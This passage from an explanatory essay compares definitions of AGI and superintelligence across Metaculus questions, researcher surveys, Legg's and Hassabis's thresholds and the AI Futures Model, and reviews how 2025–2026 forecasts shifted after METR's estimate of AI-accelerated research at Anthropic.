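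Manifold traders disagreed about which requirements for weak AGI were still unmet. One bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the game Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" requirement. Another thought that only the Turing test and unification remained, and called the Turing test "beyond trivial" and unification "somewhat subjective". A third replied that no system had yet solved Montezuma's Revenge to the required standard.

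The clause sets one condition on how the system behaves and another on how it is built. An examiner can check whether the system can explain an SAT answer by asking it to, but might have to look inside to check that it wasn't cobbled together. A system could meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a company takes one language model and trains it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model has a single set of weights and no separate game-playing part, so its construction looks unified. But it may be no better than before at any other game, and some forecasters would say that it is effectively a set of specialists. Others reply that any network able to pass all four tests and talk about them would have to be fairly general.

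As described so far, System A fails regardless of the clause because none of its four specialists can take any of the tests. A fairer version would combine a chatbot, a pronoun resolver, a mathematics solver that reads images, and an Atari player. The switch would send each test to the right part, and each part would pass. But this version is plainly cobbled together, and it would still fail because the chatbot can't see the game and the Atari player can't talk.

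System B would probably pass if its language model took all four tests itself. Its Go player and structure predictor would be irrelevant, because the clause allows a system to have extra tools. The case is harder if the language model hands Montezuma's Revenge to a specialised Atari player and watches the screen. The language model could name the objects and report its progress, so it would satisfy the examples. But a specialist would have passed the test, which the note in brackets rules out. The note states the purpose of the clause, so it should prevail and this version of System B should fail, although two of the three judges could easily decide otherwise.

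The Manifold market avoided detailed criteria. Its creator would resolve it to "yes" if weak AGI seemed to have arrived and a majority of industry experts agreed. One trader compared this to asking a car salesman how good the car is. The creator expected to regard the systems of 2025 as weak AGI but bet on "no", doubting that the experts would say so. The market's price therefore partly measured what experts would be willing to announce. With strict criteria, forecasters can instead end up predicting an argument over wording. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch people out.

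### The stronger question

Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". It includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose the machine. Longterm Wiki lists the other tests. The system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent. It has to get at least 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, and only its first answer to each problem counts. It also has to average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.

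The MMLU condition sets a minimum for the average score and a minimum for each subject. A system with perfect scores in 35 subjects and 75% in the other 22 would pass with an average just above 90%, while one with perfect scores in 56 subjects and 70% in the last would fail despite an average above 99%. Because each question belongs to one subject, the exam can't distinguish a general system from 57 specialist models and a switch that sends each question to the right one.

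*When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires a unified system, which should be able to explain its reasoning on a question, or report its progress and identify objects while building the car. A note again says that this requirement is meant to exclude systems cobbled together from sub-systems. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a statement from the developers or the majority vote of a special committee.

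The model car makes the clause harder to apply. Robots commonly have a separate controller that turns an instruction such as "pick up the wheel" into joint movements. If a judge treats that controller as a specialised sub-system, hardly any robot could pass. A more sensible reading would allow parts that serve many tasks and exclude a part built only to assemble this model. System A would fail under either reading. System B would need a robot body and a language model good enough to run it, and could then pass without being better than people at anything. Even so, the software researcher Andy Matuschak comments that criteria like these look more like "a weak ASI" than AGI.

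The requirement for physical work is an important difference between this question and definitions of superintelligence that count only cognitive tasks. A system could far surpass every scientist in the world and still not meet this question's criteria because it mishandles a small plastic wheel.

In early December 2026, the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The table compares earlier forecasts on the site. Its last row covers a third question, on the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence.

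| Question | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | About six weeks earlier |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | More than two and a half years earlier |
| Weak AGI to superintelligence | 32.8 months | 28.1 months | About five months shorter |

The forecast for weak AGI has been steady. In November 2024 it was 2 October 2027, and it has moved by only about a month in the nearly two years since, despite rapid progress in AI. The forecast for general AI moved much more over a shorter time. A likely reason is that the remaining obstacles to resolving the weaker question are mostly procedural. Improving a model's mathematical ability doesn't revive the Loebner contest or remove SAT exams from the training data, and a company has little to gain from teaching its best model to play a 1980s video game. Forecasters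 may also have started closer to the right date.

### Superintelligence within seven days

casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, wrote the third question. It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each field. The examples include Nobel-worthy science, software design, original art, psychotherapy, professional sport, and preparing and serving food. The machine that surpasses everyone at everything except cooking would therefore fail.

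This threshold is easier to meet than Good's definition in that the AI only has to equal the best person, but much harder in that it includes physical tasks. An AI that lacks some abilities still counts if it can acquire any missing ability in less than seven days, with internet access and about as much computing power as other AIs of its time.

Unlike the two AGI questions, this one explicitly allows a collection of specialists, as long as the AI can design them. The AI might design one robot that beats professional footballers and another that performs brain surgery, though neither could do the other's job. The robots would not be superintelligent, but the AI that can produce both on demand would be, even if it could do neither job itself.

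System A fails this test because it cannot design or learn anything. It would still fail with a thousand specialists, unless they covered every human task. System B's result depends on whether its language model could build the specialists it lacks. Writing and training a program for some board game within a week sounds feasible, but designing a robot surgeon as good as the best human, and showing within the same week that it works, would be far harder. Drexler's comprehensive AI services could qualify if their development service were fast enough and the judges accepted a collection of services as "an AI".

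On the same website, a set of specialised systems fails the AGI questions if people cobbled it together, but can count towards superintelligence if an AI assembled it. This difference is reasonable because if an AI can make a specialised system for any task, the systems it makes are evidence of its general ability, whereas systems that people built are mostly evidence of what those people could do.

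The median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 28.1 in October 2026. Half of the probability then lay between about 8 months and almost 10 years, a range so wide that the median is not very informative. A companion question asks about a "superintelligent oracle", roughly a system that answers questions and need not act. In October 2025 its median was 22.4 months, about ten months shorter than the median for full superintelligence at that time. Most of that difference probably comes from the definition, since an oracle doesn't have to do physical tasks such as playing football. But the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 for full superintelligence, even though the oracle should not come later, because an AI that can do everything can also answer questions. The two questions had different numbers of forecasters, and forecasts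 this far ahead are evidently noisy.

Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence. This is earlier than the October 2030 forecast for general AI, although a machine that could do any human task could certainly build a model car. The forecasts may not actually contradict each other, because both distributions have long tails of late dates, which make the median of the combined time later than the sum of the two medians. No forecaster on the site gave January 2030 as the date for superintelligence.

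### Tasks and occupations in surveys of researchers

Surveys give hundreds or thousands of people a definition, usually without a procedure for deciding later who was right. The largest academic survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It used two wordings for what looks like the same event.

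One was "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The other was "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 774 researchers who answered this version gave it a 50% chance by 2116. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

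The forecast date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for automating every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and if machines can do every task, it is hard to see how any occupation could remain. Earlier surveys found the same pattern, including *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for which 352 researchers answered similar questions.

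| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 paper offers several possible explanations and does not choose among them:

- Order of questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have made the whole change seem further away.
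- Disruption. Only the wording about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may have allowed for a disaster when they answered the other.
- Interpretation. Some may have thought of "tasks" as mental and "occupations" as including physical work, or may have thought about when employers would really replace people, despite the instruction not to.

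The surveys can't separate these explanations, because the two versions differ in several ways. A survey that changed only the preceding questions, or only the instruction about disruption, would be more informative.

Another possibility is that a researcher might expect some machine to do each task better than people, but think that nobody will yet be able to combine those machines into a good surgeon or teacher. The chain with unreliable hand-offs often failed in this way, even though every part worked well. On this view, 2047 would be the date for a complete set of specialists and 2116 the date for combining them. The view is coherent only if coordinating the work doesn't count as a task, and nothing in the survey shows that many researchers reasoned this way.

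Neither wording requires a single system. "Unaided machines" is plural, and an enormous collection of separate programs and robots would satisfy the task condition without any switch between them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, makes this explicit. Its threshold is the point at which machines are "collectively" able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The four parts of System A would count the same towards this total whether or not anyone had joined them.

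The 2019 definition is also much easier to satisfy than "every task", because it allows machines to fail at a tenth of tasks and doesn't require them to be cheaper. Yet researchers in that survey gave machines a 50% chance of meeting it by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers paid little attention to the exact percentage or comparison group and answered with their general sense of when machines would catch up with people. Asking about occupations instead of tasks, by contrast, moved the date by decades.

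These dates are best read as a record of opinion when the forecasts were made. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worse than the experts. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

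The Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel of experts in 2025. It asks them about whole scenarios for 2030, which avoids some of the trouble with definitions. Panellists estimate what share of the panel will choose each scenario, in 2030, as the closest match to the world. In the first results, published in November 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario of rapid progress. The question will have a definite answer because the institute can count the votes. But like the Manifold market, it measures expected opinion, and by 2030 the panellists may be used to abilities that would have amazed them in 2025.

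One question in the institute's 2022 tournament left the verdict to a single philosopher, Nick Bostrom. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. At about the same time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2028. Part of this difference must come from the threshold, because a system could pass the four tests in the Metaculus question without convincing Bostrom. But the two groups of forecasters also differed, and the tournament's superforecasters gave lower estimates than its experts on most questions about AI. The two figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

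### Legg's and Hassabis's thresholds

On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By minimal AGI, Legg means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. His term "full AGI" would cover everything human minds can achieve, including the work of the greatest scientists and artists.

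Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, or in 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He also proposes an "Einstein test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

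The two forecasts are compatible. Legg's date is one or two years earlier, but most of the difference could come from the definitions. An ordinary person can't derive general relativity, so a minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and still fail Hassabis's test for years.

The Einstein test doesn't fit Hassabis's own definition well. It is a single task in one field, so a system could pass it without being able to comfort a child or run a shop. It is also a very strict test of human-level intelligence, since nearly every human who ever lived would fail it. It works best as a check on original invention, an ability Hassabis thinks current systems lack. Even then, the developers would have to make sure no later physics had leaked into the training data.

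System A would meet neither man's threshold. System B would meet Legg's if its language model were as capable as a typical person across cognitive tasks, and the four specialists would make little difference. Neither threshold is for superintelligence. Minimal AGI is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, and far below their threshold for ASI.

### Which dates differ because the definitions differ

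The table lists the thresholds with their latest dates, and whether a collection of separate specialists could meet them.

| Threshold | Forecast | Would a collection of specialists count? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | 65% before 2028 | No, it has to be one agent |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Median September 2027 | No |
| AGI (Hassabis) | 2028 or 2029 | No, it has to be one system |
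| General AI (Metaculus) | Median April 2030 | No |
| Superintelligent AI (casens) | Median 28 months after weak AGI | Yes, if an AI can design them in a week |
| 90% of paid tasks (2019 survey) | 50% by 2060 | Yes |
| Every task (2023 survey) | 50% by 2047 | Yes |
| Every occupation (2023 survey) | 50% by 2116 | Yes |

The thresholds that a loose collection of AI systems could meet mostly have the latest forecast dates. They would have the earliest if requiring a single system were the main obstacle, so other parts of the definitions and the years in which people answered must matter more. The surveys include physical work, require machines to do nearly everything, and are at least three years old.

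Comparisons in which the forecasters and the year stay roughly the same give the clearest evidence that definitions matter. On Metaculus in October 2026, requiring a robot, harder exams and a longer Turing test moved the median forecast by about three years. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median by 69 years, although that figure includes the effects of the preceding questions and the different instructions.

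In other cases the definition stayed the same and forecasters' opinions changed. The criteria for general AI did not become easier between October 2025 and December 2026, yet the median forecast moved from June 2033 to April 2030. Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, so most of the change came after that.

Some forecasters avoid the word "AGI" and use a threshold closer to what they want to predict. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test is about coding, so it doesn't apply to System A's Go player, and the coder can pass it whether it is one model or many.

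## How forecasting models get from AI research ability to a date for superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a computer simulation of AI progress with five milestones, starting with the Automated Coder and ending with superintelligence. The simulation mainly tracks how far AI can automate and speed up the software side of AI research. It doesn't measure skill at law, medicine or most other subjects, so its date for superintelligence depends on how the AI Futures Project connects research ability to other abilities.

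### Five milestones

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Key task |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace its researchers too, even if each were as skilled as the best one | Key task |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | Key task |
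| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Breadth |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Breadth |

A system could reach the first three milestones, but not the last two, while being useless outside AI research. The definitions also limit computing power so that a system can't qualify by brute force. The coders may use up to 5% of the company's supply, and the part of a SAR that chooses and interprets experiments may use up to 1%.

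None of the definitions requires a single system. A SAR needs the coding ability of an AC and the judgement of the best researcher, and the simulation tracks these two skills separately. If one company built a superb coding system and another a system with superb research judgement, joining them with an orchestrator might produce a SAR. So merging specialised systems could reach one of the milestones on the way to superintelligence, but not superintelligence itself.

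For TED-AI, the AI Futures Project replaces "virtually all cognitive tasks" with a more testable criterion. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. An ASI must do the same at the much higher standard of twice the gap.

This definition answers several questions that other definitions leave open. "Virtually all" means 95%, and a machine that can't cook or play football can still pass. Most jobs combine many tasks, so System A would fail no matter how many specialists it had, unless something joined their results. System B might use the three months to train specialists for jobs that its language model does badly. The Metaculus question on superintelligence similarly allows an AI a week to acquire missing abilities.

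### What "twice the gap" means

Suppose that the median professional scores 100 at some task and the best human scores 160. The gap is 60, so an ASI has to beat the best human by 120:

160 + 2 × (160 − 100) = 280

It must do this at virtually every cognitive task, so scores of 280 in mathematics and 170 in contract law would not be enough. A TED-AI would need only 160.

The threshold for ASI depends on the scale used to measure the gap. Suppose the median professional takes 60 minutes to check a set of accounts and the best takes 20. Measured in minutes, the gap is 40, and an ASI would have to beat the best professional by twice that, finishing in 20 − 80 = −60 minutes, which is impossible. Measured in sets per hour, the median is 1 and the best is 3, so an ASI would need 7, or about nine minutes per set. Measured as a ratio, the gap is threefold, so an ASI would have to be nine times as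 fast as the best professional, taking just over two minutes.

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by measuring the gap in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a result lies from the middle of a group. It imagines an unlimited supply of people produced in the same way as the real group, for example on parallel Earths, and works out what percentage of them the AI would outperform. It then converts that percentage into standard deviations by assuming that ability follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. For ASI, the imagined group is everyone who took the SAT, all trained for the job in question, so that the bar doesn't depend on how many people enter each profession.

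Percentiles solve the problem only within the human range, where the fastest accountant ranks first on every scale. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so a SIAR would have to be 9.3 above it. Only about one person in 10<sup>20</sup> would be that good, and perhaps 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. Nobody can observe what such a person could do, so calling a given AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median means extrapolating from the human distribution far beyond any evidence.

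The size of the group also matters. The best of 3.5 million people is about 5 standard deviations above the median, which would put an ASI 15 standard deviations above the median. Tasks with a ceiling, such as tic-tac-toe, are also a problem. The definition is useful for deciding when a simulation should stop, but it would be very hard to use as a test of a real system.

### Setting a date for the Automated Coder

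The original way of dating the first milestone uses METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizon and guess what horizon an AC would need.

For example, suppose the horizon is two hours now and an AC needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is about ten doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the AC arrives in 40 months. Requiring three years instead of one would add only about six months. Whether the doublings speed up matters more. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

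If an AI will one day outperform people at coding tasks of any length, its horizon will then be infinite, so the authors prefer a curve that reaches infinity. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo calculated that using a plain exponential instead would delay his AC date by five years, to 2034. He was also unsure whether an AC needs a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure, because METR needs longer tasks and has to pay skilled people to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

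In August 2026 the forecasters added two more methods, explained in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

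The main weakness is the starting value. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives May 2027 with a starting value of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, and May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and a doubling time of five months.

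The other new method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The forecasters then guess how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue reflects work that customers pay for rather than test scores, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Growth rates can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a larger share of the total.

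All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took this as some reason for confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The update concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views.

### From research taste to a date for ASI

After the AC, progress in the simulation depends mostly on research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because even unlimited coders must share limited computing power for experiments.

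The main measure of AI capability is effective compute, the actual computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Efficiency grows according to

dS/dt = S<sup>1−β</sup> × T × X

where S is software efficiency, T is research taste, X is the rate at which the company can run experiments, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Better taste improves the software, which produces better AI, which has better taste.

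Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether taste improves faster than further improvements get harder. In the median case of December 2025, each doubling of effective compute improved taste by about 19% but made the next improvement about 24% harder. If nothing but taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would therefore take about 20% longer than the last. If the two percentages were swapped, each doubling would take about 14% less time than the last, and progress would accelerate.

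Nobody knows these percentages precisely. In 38% of the simulations based on co-author Eli Lifland's estimates, taste alone was enough for acceleration. Other simulations reached ASI because the supply of computing power kept growing. Some simulations went from SAR to ASI within months, while in others the acceleration faded and ASI came only after computing power had increased further.

The simulation also needs an assumption about how valuable extreme research taste is. It sets the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median researcher's, and applies the same ratio to each further gap of that size. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is three of these gaps above the median, so its taste would be 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 times the median. Evidence from humans can't confirm that experiments vary this much in value, or that a mind could reliably choose the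 best ones.

The AI Futures Project calls the step from research ability to general ability "very rough". In its simulation, a single setting places TED-AI a chosen number of gaps above SAR, where one gap is the distance between the median and the best researcher. If the setting is two gaps, the simulation counts AI as matching the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks once its research taste is two gaps above the best human's. It doesn't check whether the AI can also run a hospital's finances or negotiate a lease.

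The results are also sensitive to this setting. At 19% per doubling of effective compute, improving taste by a factor of 3.7 takes about 7.6 doublings, so choosing two gaps instead of one means TED-AI requires nearly 200 times as much effective compute. That might delay it by weeks if research is accelerating fast, or by years if it isn't.

There are two reasons to expect some connection. A SAR could work on the missing abilities, though slowly where feedback takes years, and language models' abilities have tended to improve together. But neither reason determines the number of gaps, which could differ between fields. Law might need one and psychotherapy five, so the date for "virtually all" tasks would depend on the slowest fields rather than a typical one.

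### Models that count automated tasks

Older forecasting models define their threshold by the share of tasks that AI can do. The AI Futures Project describes two, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both start from an estimate, based partly on the human brain, of the effective compute needed to train an AGI. They divide AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must increase to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them.

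Suppose automating all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them (an invented figure), and each tenfold increase automates an equal share. Each tenfold increase then adds 20 percentage points, so AI can do 60% of the tasks after a hundredfold increase. As the share rises, AI does more of the research, which brings the next increase sooner.

For tasks on the modeller's list, the share of tasks measures range directly, so there is no need to estimate all the other skills from one. It also treats a thousand separate specialists like one general system if they cover the same tasks. But it doesn't measure how far AI surpasses people. An AI that did every task just well enough to replace a human worker would reach 100% and still fall short of the 280 that an ASI needs in the example. The AI Futures Model has the opposite problem, because it measures superhuman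 performance in one field and has to assume how wide the AI's range is.

Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 review, the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecasting model behind it predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, in 2027 or 2028. The December 2025 model put this date three to five years later, mostly because the project had corrected its estimate of how much early automation speeds up research. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the AC.

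| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its measurements, new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement about what an AC needs, cutting the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

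The medians are highly uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. From that month, the forecasters also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. They had not previously settled whether to do this, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

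Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. All the authors now expected a SAR in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

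Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

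Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
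2. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the required gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the first two steps depend heavily on their assumptions and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

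Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then reran the simulation and kept only the runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a SAR. The few of Kokotajlo's runs that would have passed this filter used combinations of settings that he had considered unlikely. Also requiring the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 times in May moved the date later.

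Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They are not fully independent of the simulation. For one of them, an extrapolation of research taste, the authors also used the simulation's surviving runs to judge which settings were plausible. Several others use self-reports or other data from Anthropic. The authors say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made errors, but they think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They have not worked out why their model was wrong. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

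To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. This matters more for the breadth milestones than for a SAR, since many remote jobs consist largely of work without clear answers.

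Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely and warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But he accepts that a SAR would quickly lead to a TED-AI or an ASI by building better AI. He therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project mostly about when a SAR will arrive, and much less about the step from a SAR to those broader systems.

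### Reasons to expect a longer wait

An AI can improve quickly at short research tasks and still be far from a SAR. For example, a company's agents might complete 25% of half-day research tasks without help, and 50% six months later. The ratio of successes to failures would have tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1. If it kept tripling every six months, the agents would complete 95% of such tasks after about 16 more months. But a SAR also has to carry out projects lasting months and decide which ones are worth starting.

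Evidence on research taste is mixed. In a test by Epoch AI, two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from another group in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The two findings may be compatible, since picking the best of several proposed experiments is easier than thinking of a good one.

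In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The essay came out in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even Mowshowitz, who considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility, would be surprised but not shocked if, without any deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

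A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing research among many workers could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Model partly accounts for this by treating the speed-up in coding as roughly the square root of the increase in coding labour, so 10,000 times as much labour makes coding about 100 times faster. It also assumes that the main bottleneck is computing power for experiments rather than the time each experiment takes, an assumption Kokotajlo has said he wants to examine further. If each decisive experiment takes three months and depends on the result of the previous one, a company can complete only four a year, however many AI researchers it has.
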